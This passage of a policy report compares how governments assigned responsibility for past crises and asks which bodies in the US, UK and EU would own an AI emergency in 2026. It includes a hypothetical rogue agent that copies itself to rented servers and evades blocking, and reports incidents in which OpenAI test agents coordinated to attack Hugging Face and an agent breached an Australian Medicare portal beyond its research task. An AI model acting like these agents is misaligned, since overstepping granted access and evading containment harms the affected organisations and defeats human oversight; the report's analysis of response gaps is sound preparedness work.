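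The three-way lead also left some people asking who was in charge. In February 2021 the senior Democrat and senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee complained that the response seemed disjointed and asked the president for a single leader. The White House replied that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was leading it. GAO later found that agencies valued the coordination group, but that information sharing between them had often been slow.

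The attack on Colonial Pipeline exposed a different weakness, because no law required the company to tell CISA, the agency that was supposed to lead the help to the victim. On 7 May 2021 the company found that criminals had locked some of its computers, and it shut down a pipeline that carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. It told the FBI but not CISA, which learned of the attack from the FBI. CISA's acting head told senators a few days later that he did not think the company would otherwise have called.

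PPD-41 does not assign a lead agency for the consequences of an attack, such as drivers queuing for petrol, so the White House gave that part of the response to the Department of Energy. The pipeline restarted after five days. The company spent most of that time on its own recovery, and it is not obvious that a single federal owner would have shortened the shutdown.

Within three weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. In 2022 Congress passed a similar requirement for other critical infrastructure, with 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2022 requirement can't take effect until CISA issues a detailed rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

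The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which puts PPD-41 into practice, dates from December 2016. CISA published a draft replacement in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025, but had not issued a final version by mid-2025. The 2016 plan describes the agency structure that existed before Congress created CISA in 2018.

### South Korea between two coronaviruses

South Korea handled an outbreak badly in 2015 and faced another less than five years later. In May 2015 a man came home from the Middle East with MERS, which kills about a third of diagnosed patients. A hospital in Seoul suspected the disease and reported it. According to South Korea's state auditors, the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) put off testing him for more than a day because he had been in Bahrain, where nobody had reported a case. The outbreak infected 186 people, nearly all of them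 in or through hospitals, and killed 38.

The government kept its four-level alert scale at the second level throughout the outbreak. As cases grew, the lead moved up from the KCDC to more senior officials in the health ministry, while the ministry responsible for public safety opened its own headquarters. The health ministry refused to name the affected hospitals for 18 days after the first confirmed case, so patients kept going to them. On 4 June the mayor of Seoul announced at a late-night press conference that an infected doctor had attended a meeting of more than 1,500 people. The ministry disputed his account. The dispute was similar to the one between Louisiana and the federal government in 2005, but it took place on live television.

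The changes that followed dealt with each of these points. The government raised the KCDC's director to the rank of vice-minister and made the agency responsible for disease control at every alert level. Parliament required officials to publish where infected people had been, and let them use phone and card records to find out. New rules let regulators approve a test quickly in an emergency, so private laboratories would not have to wait for the government's test.

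On 17 December 2019, KCDC experts also practised for a scenario in which a Korean family returned from China with an unexplained pneumonia, Reuters reported the following March. They worked out how to identify an unknown virus and test for it, a stage that the American exercise four months earlier did not cover.

South Korea confirmed its first Covid-19 case on 20 January 2020, at almost the same time as the United States. A week later officials met the country's test makers at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval for a working kit. They approved the first kit 15 days after the first case, and 25 days before the FDA let American laboratories use their own tests. By the middle of March South Korea had tested about 290,000 people and the United States about 60,000, according to Reuters, or roughly thirty times as many per head in South Korea.

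A large outbreak at a church in the city of Daegu tested the new chain of command. Doctors identified the first case there on 18 February. Five days later, on 23 February, the government raised the alert to its highest level, and the prime minister then took over the wider government response from the KCDC, which went on running disease control. Daily cases peaked at about 900 at the end of the month and fell below 100 by mid-March.

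Factors other than the law also helped South Korea. It had a strong biotechnology industry, one national health insurer and an outbreak that began largely in a single congregation, whose members officials could list and test. Hospitals had spent money on isolation rooms after MERS. People also remembered the 2015 outbreak, and many wore masks before anybody told them to. But the reforms harmed some patients' privacy. Officials published their routes in such detail that neighbours could identify them, and in March 2020 the country's human rights commission asked officials to publish less.

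### Coordinators appointed for one event

When no existing agency is suited to own an emergency, governments often appoint someone to manage it. The best-known American example is Ron Klain's appointment during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. On 30 September a Dallas hospital diagnosed Ebola in a man who had arrived from Liberia, and two of his nurses caught it from him. One of them had taken a commercial flight with a slight fever after checking with the CDC. The hospital, the state and the CDC were each responsible for part of the problem. On 17 October President Obama named Klain, a lawyer and former White House official with no medical training, to coordinate the response.

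Klain had no legal authority to command anyone. His influence came from the president's backing and his knowledge of how to get decisions out of departments. In December Congress approved about $5.4 billion for fighting Ebola at home and abroad, which gave the agencies funds to coordinate. No one else caught the disease in the United States. But a week after Klain's appointment, the governors of New York and New Jersey imposed their own quarantine on returning health workers. He could not stop them, and federal officials learned about it late.

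Klain's appointment is evidence that one person with access to the president can be in place within days and end arguments between agencies. He should not be credited with stopping an epidemic in the United States, because Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill, and American hospitals could contain it once their staff had the right equipment and training. He left in February 2015. The White House later set up a permanent office for global health threats, which the Trump administration merged into another office in 2018.

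Allen in 2010, Neuberger in 2021 and the Treasury's second permanent secretary in 2007 were all temporary coordinators who started after the emergency had begun. Allen started eleven days after the explosion, and Neuberger about two months after the discovery. A temporary coordinator can fix overlap and a stalled handover, but cannot shorten the delay before somebody decides to appoint one. Coordinators are also limited to the powers and equipment that already exist, and in these cases the second permanent secretary had no law for taking over a bank and Allen had no submarines.

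### What the successes had in common

| Field | Failure | Main change | Next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK banks | Northern Rock, 2007: 161 days to a settled outcome | One body can sell a failing bank, and must warn the Treasury | Silicon Valley Bank UK, 2023 | Sold in under 65 hours |
| Oil spills | *Exxon Valdez*, 1989: polluter in charge, little federal money | Coordinator directs everyone, with a trust fund | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Clear lead at once, but 12 weeks to stop the oil |
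| Cyber attacks | Sony and the personnel office, 2014–15: unclear whom to call | Three leads, one for each task | SolarWinds, 2020, and Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Group formed within days, but late discovery and a missed call |
| Epidemics | MERS, 2015: several headquarters, hospital names secret for 18 days | Disease agency leads, with fast approval of tests | Covid-19, early 2020 | First test kit approved in 15 days |
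| Ebola in the US | Dallas, 2014: no one above the hospital, state and CDC | A temporary coordinator | None, as the post ended in 2015 | No further infections in the US, mostly for other reasons |

South Korea's epidemic response in 2020 and the British bank sale are the two clearest successes. They share four features, which also appear to differing degrees in the other cases.

- *A legal duty to notify.* The Bank of England must warn the Treasury, and Korean doctors must report suspected cases. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline had no such duty, and CISA heard about the attack from the FBI.
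- *A fixed trigger.* British officials had to decide whether a bank was "failing or likely to fail", and the Koreans had their four alert levels. Neither trigger works by itself, since South Korea had the same levels in 2015 and did not use them. What made the British one bite was the deadline of Monday's opening.
- *A plan that people had exercised.* Exercises helped only if somebody acted on them. The British rehearsals of 2004 found the right fault and changed nothing before 2007.
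- *Money attached.* In Britain the deposit insurance scheme stood ready to pay insured savers if the bank went under. South Korea paid for the tests of suspected patients, so test makers knew that they would have a buyer.

The oil spill law included a duty to notify, a trigger, money and a plan, of which the plan was the weakest. Deepwater Horizon suggests that a fifth feature, the capacity to act, matters at least as much. The Bank of England could sell a bank itself, and the KCDC could draw on laboratories that were willing and able to make tests, but the Coast Guard had to rely on BP to reach the well. The Bradford & Bingley case also supports those who stress capacity, because new powers speeded up the response before anybody had redrawn the responsibilities.

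Nobody can say how much each feature contributed, because governments usually introduced them together. South Korea changed its law, its agency's rank, its hospitals and its testing rules within a few years. The crises that tested the fixes also varied in difficulty, since the British bank was small and solvent and the oil well was a mile underwater. Officials' experience could also explain why some responses went better. Jung Eun-kyeong, who led the KCDC in 2020, had worked on the MERS response, and the government had disciplined her over it. A country that copied the Korean law might not have an official like her. By contrast, two decades separated the two oil spills, enough time for most people who remembered the first one to retire.

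The next emergency also tended to resemble the last one, which helps reforms written with the last failure in mind. Silicon Valley Bank UK had a run, as Northern Rock had, and Covid-19 was caused by another coronavirus. SolarWinds looked much less like the incidents that came before PPD-41, because the attackers came in through a trusted software update. The government took longer to notice it than any of the other emergencies.

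## Who would own an AI emergency today

No statute in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union names a lead agency for an AI emergency, meaning an event that an AI system causes or drives and that needs a response within hours or days. Anyone who took charge of one in December 2026 would have to use powers written for hackers, epidemics, unsafe products or failing banks. Owning such an emergency means doing six jobs: detecting it, declaring it, commanding the response, compelling an AI developer to act, warning the public, and paying. In the tables below, a job is "held" if one body clearly has it, "contested" if several can claim it, and "empty" if nobody has the power to do it. These labels are judgements, and some could change within a day if a president or prime minister were determined to act.

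### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Five days earlier he had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than statutes, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The government's term now covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, according to Marine Corps guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so a federal document about an "SI incident" may concern a faulty chatbot.

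RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprinted the announcement. Trump put four officials in charge: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told them to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology and protect Americans' interests, but he did not mention emergencies.

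The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian version of a Politico story based on a copy of the charter, describes a broad remit to find ways to make government and industry readier to respond to threats. The remit covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and the emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply. But the Force is to recommend improvements that agencies can make under their existing powers, and to leave the main work of managing risk to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report.

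The Force's job is to advise on how the government should respond to an AI emergency. Published accounts don't describe any power to give orders to the FBI or to the cyber security agency, CISA. Some of its members, including the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, can give orders in their own departments, so a meeting of the Force could settle a lot if they agreed.

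The Force is also temporary. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) counts its 120 days from the adoption of the charter, which would make 12 February 2027 the last day. Wiles can extend the Force or hand its functions to an agency, but until she decides, no official outside it can plan on it being there in the spring. CNA's *Trump AI task force leaders to meet on Thursday, vice chair says* reported that Kupor expected only four or five people to work for it full-time.

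The leaders divided the work among themselves. Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, oversee the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September. This division is reasonable for writing a report, but in an emergency Michael would receive the warning, Kupor would deal with the failed hospitals and banks, and Ferguson would look for whoever was responsible.

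The Force may eventually have money to offer, if Congress or an agency provides it. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*, a second-hand account of an interview with Kupor, lists securing federal contingency funding among the Force's plans. The article does not give an amount or explain what the money would pay for.

### Companies report to Washington because it asks them to

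After the first meeting, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents, but no general federal law requires developers to report incidents to anybody. Michael's committee is supposed to build a system for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards.) The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the same account.

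Officials have not ruled out a legal duty to notify. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists whether to require notification among the subjects in the charter. On 17 October Clayton explained why the Force was considering it, citing AI agents that Anthropic had been testing and that had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department. He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems: "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there" (MeriTalk, 2026). Such an instruction works on a company that knows the agent is its own and wants to stay on good terms with the government.

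Meanwhile the administration is relying on the accord. On 3 December it met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor watching the safety of its models by the end of the month, and a minimum standard for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could improve detection inside these six companies, but they would not see a model that somebody else had downloaded and altered. Kupor also wants the government to check companies' claims for itself, and told an interviewer that the government would not "sit around and wait" for the companies, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

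British law is stricter about failing banks. A Bank of England official who delays warning the Treasury may be breaking the law, whereas an AI company that delays a warning risks displeasing the White House, with consequences that may be serious but are hard to predict.

### Federal agencies with a piece of the job

If an AI system attacked computer networks, the agencies would probably start with President Obama's arrangement, which splits the lead among the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton runs the intelligence office and also chairs the Force, so he could be both one of three equal leads and the chairman of a body that wants to coordinate all three.

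CISA has the most relevant job, but its staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025. In September 2025 it stopped funding a centre that had passed cyber warnings to state and local governments, and the centre now charges its members. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect a system, but it can only advise a private hospital or bank. Its smaller staff would matter most in a large attack, when hundreds of organisations would want advice in the same week.

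The National Cyber Director, an office Congress created in 2021, seems the obvious coordinator, but Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, doubts that it works as one. It has 85 staff, and two specialists he quotes found when it opened that it had many duties but few powers of its own. In practice, its influence depends on how close the director is to the president.

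Frazier's evidence is an executive order that the White House drafted in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. The order would have had the government evaluate powerful models before release and help vulnerable organisations protect themselves. Politico reported that Bessent pushed for it because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Trump withdrew it hours before the signing ceremony, reportedly after a call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and without notifying Bessent or Cairncross. Several sources still expected Cairncross to lead the next steps. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" by statute, as it did for the official who runs trade negotiations. That would settle who coordinates, but it would not add staff, and a president could still make the decision himself at the last minute, as Trump did.

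The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the models best because it tests them before release, by agreement with the developers. It might recognise from an attacker's behaviour which model was involved, but it cannot order a company to do anything. The FTC can demand documents and ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, but these powers suit cases that last for months.

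The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, with representatives from the FBI and the National Security Division. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the task force's duties, which include preventing conflicts between federal prosecutors' work and acting as the department's main contact for Clayton's Force. This could save time because Clayton would know whom to call, but it could also add a step between him and the FBI.

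Congress has the same trouble dividing responsibility for AI. Democrats won both houses in November, and Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons predicts that regulators will neglect a problem they share, but these committee leaders' fear of losing jurisdiction over AI can leave it just as divided.

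### The states have the reporting laws

The clearest American duty to report an AI incident comes from California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

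The definition is narrow. It includes losing control of a model if that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic event, which under the law must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent stopped card payments for a day without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also passed a law, so a developer may soon have to describe the same event to officials in several states on different timetables. None of those officials can direct a response outside their own state. The reports are still valuable because they would give someone in government a written account of the event.

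The federal government does not fully support these laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and its new Super Intelligence Task Force has taken over that work. The officials who serve as the Force's contact on AI crime may therefore also go to court against the states whose laws require companies to report.

| Job | Who could do it in the United States | Status |
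|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developers and their auditors; CAISI for models; CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency for attacks; California's emergency office | Contested, and dependent on companies |
| Declare | The president; the homeland security secretary for a "significant" cyber incident | Held for cyber attacks, contested for anything else |
| Command | CISA, the FBI and the intelligence director, each for one task; the Super Intelligence Force; the National Cyber Director | Contested |
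| Compel a developer | The Justice Department, the FTC or a state, through a court; the president in a war or threat of war | Empty for a direct order in peacetime |
| Warn the public | The White House, CISA, the agency for each sector, state governors | Contested |
| Pay | A small federal cyber response fund; FEMA's disaster fund if the president makes a declaration | Held for cyber attacks, contested for anything else |

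A 2021 law lets the homeland security secretary declare a significant incident, which allows CISA to spend from a fund for helping victims. Congress provided $100 million for the fund over five years. That would help send specialists to a few dozen hospitals, but it is far too little to replace a national payments system.

### Britain: a prime minister's committee and no AI regulator

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for AI until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and dissolved it. Most of it went to an enlarged business department under Jonathan Reynolds, while digital transformation and online harms moved to the culture department. Kanishka Narayan now attends Cabinet, the first AI minister to do so (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*). One technology executive thought that a minister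 with this standing could get departments to work together, but warned that reorganising would cause friction (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*). In an emergency in the following months, a duty officer with an old contact list might have called a department that no longer existed.

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. The new committee is meant to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Attackers had targeted the benefits system days earlier, and Burnham thought they had probably used AI tools.

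A committee chaired by the prime minister has the authority that the health secretary lacked in February 2020. Ministers who have discussed AI every month will also know more about it than ministers meeting for the first time in a crisis. But a standing committee mostly makes policy. COBR, the government's crisis committee, still runs emergencies, and the announcement left open when an AI problem would move to COBR. Burnham could decide this himself, since he can chair both, but he might decide late, as Johnson did.

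The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises the government, but it has no legal power to inspect the models. Burnham described its work with companies as an offer of expertise. In a letter that the government published, the institute warned him that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying Politico, reports that the institute also warned that if AI systems start improving themselves without people, the signs may appear only after the process has begun. The institute has the best chance of detecting such an emergency, but may therefore detect it late.

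For attacks on computer networks, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is much better placed. It grades incidents from 6 up to 1, and the top grade, a national cyber emergency, covers sustained disruption of essential services with severe consequences or loss of life. In an emergency of that grade, ministers lead the response, normally through COBR, while the NCSC coordinates departments and works with the police. The grades resemble the fixed triggers that helped in other fields, and the NCSC can assign one without first establishing whether an AI or a person carried out the attack.

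The NCSC cannot order a hospital or an AI company to disconnect a machine. That power would have to come from regulators, who cover one sector each, or from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act allows ministers to make emergency regulations with almost the force of an Act of Parliament if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which it defines to include disruption of health services and of the supply of money. In principle, ministers could order a cloud company to shut down an attacker's machines that afternoon. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. No government has ever used this part of the Act.

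Britain's incident-reporting rules fall short of what the government wants. An NHS hospital trust must report a serious incident affecting its network within 72 hours. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cut this to 24 hours for a first report and extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Burnham has promised to pass it. The bill does not cover government services, and ministers have agreed only to review whether to include them. Banks already have to report incidents to their regulators promptly. No rule requires anyone to report an AI model simply because it is dangerous.

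| Job | Who could do it in the United Kingdom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The NCSC for attacks; the AI Security Institute for models, with the developers' consent; sector regulators | Held for attacks, contested for models |
| Declare | The NCSC for the grade of an attack; the prime minister or another senior minister for a national response | Held, at the prime minister's discretion |
| Command | COBR, with a lead department; the AI Cabinet Committee and the AI minister could also claim a part | Held for cyber attacks, contested for anything else |
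| Compel a developer | Ministers, through emergency regulations | Empty in ordinary law |
| Warn the public | The NCSC for technical advice; the Cabinet Office's alerts to mobile phones; ministers | Held |
| Pay | The Treasury, which can release money before Parliament votes on it | Held |

Britain has fewer contested jobs than the United States, mainly because it has fewer government bodies and a prime minister who normally controls Parliament. The Budget also added £500 million for testing AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money should ease concerns about capacity, but councils and hospitals will benefit only after they have bought equipment and trained people.

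### Europe can compel a developer but cannot command a response

The European Union has almost the opposite strengths. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the AI Act, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has equivalent powers in ordinary law.

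The Commission would usually have to gather evidence before using this power, and withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop copies that are already running. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe, supervise many of the systems that companies build on these models. Some governments were late in choosing these authorities.

Several European laws require somebody to report an incident, and they did not all apply in December 2026.

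| Law | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not in practice |
| NIS2 Directive | Hospitals, power companies and other essential services, to a national cyber response team or authority | 24 hours | Yes, where national law has caught up |
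| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and payment companies, to their financial supervisor | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and 24 hours after noticing it | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA | 24 hours | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |

Accounts of whether Article 73 applies conflict because legislators delayed only some of the rules. The article covers only providers of high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and critical infrastructure. An amending law, the omnibus of 2026, postponed the chapter that defines these systems and sets out their makers' duties. That chapter now applies from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, which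 kept its start date of 2 August 2026. Article 73 therefore formally applies, but no system is legally high-risk until the postponed chapter does too. The more convincing reading is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report yet.

The reporting duty that matters for now is in Article 55 of the Act, which sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines. A company that signed it should send a first report within 2 days if its model has been involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cyber security breach and 10 days for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined, so only the Act's wording applies to it.

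The 27 national governments would command the response, since the EU treaties leave national security to them. Several European bodies help coordinate them, but none can give orders to a national agency. One network lets national cyber response teams exchange technical information, and another, EU-CyCLONe, connects the officials who manage large cyber crises. The Council, where governments meet, has its own procedure for major crises, which the country holding the rotating presidency can activate. Ireland holds the presidency until 31 December and Lithuania takes over the next day, so the chair would change during an emergency that ran over the New Year.

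European help also has to be requested. A government can ask for specialists from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private companies under contract, but only once it knows that it needs them. ENISA received €36 million over three years for the reserve.

| Job | Who could do it in the European Union | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | National cyber response teams; financial supervisors; the AI Office for models | Held for attacks in each country, contested across borders |
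| Declare | Each government for its own country; the Council presidency for the EU's crisis procedure | Contested |
| Command | National governments, with EU networks to coordinate them | Empty at EU level |
| Compel a developer | The Commission, through the AI Office, for general-purpose models; national authorities for many other systems | Held |
| Warn the public | National governments; the Commission can add its own warnings | Contested |
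| Pay | National governments; the EU Cybersecurity Reserve on request | Held nationally, small at EU level |

### One agent, three responses

Suppose that one day in December 2026 hospitals in Ohio, Leeds and Lyon lose their patient records, and card payments fail in parts of all three countries. Technicians find an AI agent that writes its own attack plans, copies itself to rented servers and changes tactics when they block it. The servers are in five countries, and whoever rented them used stolen cards. Every large AI company says it has checked and the agent is not its own. They may be right, since anyone can download some fairly capable models and run them privately.

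**Detecting it.** California's law, Article 55 and the system that Michael's committee is building yield no reports from AI developers, because no developer believes it has an incident to report. The reports come from the victims. A payment company in Lyon has at most 24 hours to report, and so does the hospital if French law follows the directive. An American bank has 36 hours to tell its regulator, and the trust in Leeds has 72. Victims may report sooner, and a hospital that cannot open its records will phone somebody within minutes. But if the agent's copies double every three hours, there are 256 times as many after 24 hours and more than 4,000 times as many after 36.

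The hospital and the payment company report to different bodies in all three places. In Britain, both cases would probably reach the NCSC quickly, because it advises every sector. In the United States, CISA might see both if the health and treasury departments passed them on. France's cyber agency could connect the French cases, but it would learn what happened in Ohio only through contacts between agencies.

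**Declaring it.** British officials can grade the attack without knowing who is behind it, and the loss of patient records and payments would support a high grade. The US homeland security secretary can also act on the effects alone. The Irish presidency of the EU Council would probably start by sharing information among governments, because some would not yet have been hit.

**Commanding the response.** Burnham would chair COBR if he judged the attack serious enough. In Washington, the FBI would want to leave some of the servers running to trace the operator, while CISA would want them off. Neither can overrule the other, so the dispute would go to the White House, where Clayton, Cairncross and Bessent would each have some claim to settle it. Trump could settle it himself if he chose to get involved. European governments could agree a common plan through their network, but any of them could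 ignore it.

The European Commission cannot use its strongest power, to fine or instruct a developer, when nobody has identified the developer. The companies that matter then are the ones renting out the servers. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to remove malicious software from computers in the United States, and did so in December 2023 after Chinese hackers had taken over hundreds of office routers. British ministers can make emergency regulations, but have never used that power. For a server abroad, the police have to ask that country's police, who may be willing to help but off duty because it is night there.

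Most big AI developers are American, and Britain and the EU might also need one of them to examine the agent and identify which model it came from. American companies would probably agree, but the US government has been willing to cut off foreign access to the most advanced models. The Straits Times noted that this policy has added to European calls for independence from Silicon Valley.

**Warning the public.** Governments in all three places can easily send a warning to most mobile phones, but writing it is harder. Patients going to British hospitals need to know to bring a list of their medicines. Shoppers need to know whether to withdraw cash, but advising them to do so could cause a run on cash machines in places where payments still work. In the United States, CISA, the Treasury, the health department and several governors could each issue different advice within hours.

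Each government pays for its own response, and hospitals would probably bear much of the cost at first. Clayton's rule for companies is that "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk. Under this rule, a government knows whom to bill only after it has worked out whose product it was. In this case that could take months, and might never happen if the person who started the agent had altered a free model and then deleted the account.

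## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed

Four incidents in 2026 tested parts of these arrangements. In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download. Between May and August Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete applications for US visas. In late November the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shut down its online services after an attack that ministers blamed on AI tools.

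Of the four incidents, only the British attack is known to have interrupted a service that millions of people use. The incidents help show who notices such an event and who hears about it, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone could command a large response.

### Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI found the attacker

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing. It moved to contain them the same day.

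In the hypothetical attack on Ohio, Leeds and Lyon, every large AI company denied that the agent was theirs. If the FBI had asked OpenAI about Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly denied involvement. Officials should treat any such denial in the first week of an attack as provisional.

On 26 August, 46 days after the attack began, OpenAI published its findings, as did METR and Redwood Research, two private groups that study the risks of AI (Fortune, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had organised around a mistaken belief that somebody would judge their work by reading the transcripts. The investigators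 warned that their automated tools may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were. The full transcripts are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check this, and Simon, who works on security at Microsoft, had to rely on the published accounts.

In the United States, a public board investigates plane crashes. Whatever the FBI and CISA did after this attack, the detailed public account came from the company whose agents had carried it out and from two private groups. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry about eight weeks after the attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FTC was also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the attack cannot have prompted it.

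### Medicare: 97 days from breach to announcement

The Australian incident has the fullest record. At a senator's request, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. The table uses the timeline in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which is based on those messages. Dates are in Australian time, so the breach is listed as 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

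| Date | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 4 |
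| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator know | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 5 |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency before it got into the portal, where it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past tests and training runs. Its email arrived at 2.42 a.m. at an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff spotted it about 35 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and started to verify the claim on Monday.

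Services Australia accepted responsibility for its own portal and had the authority to repair it. Telling anyone outside the agency took longer. The news went first to the national cyber security centre, then to a minister and then to the prime minister, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's. Meanwhile, nobody with a view of the whole government could ask whether OpenAI's agents had been anywhere else. OpenAI later confirmed that they had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

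The delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI had found no sign that the agent still had access. In a live attack, it could have been serious. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a weakness and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, the email went unread for about three times as long as an attacker would have needed.

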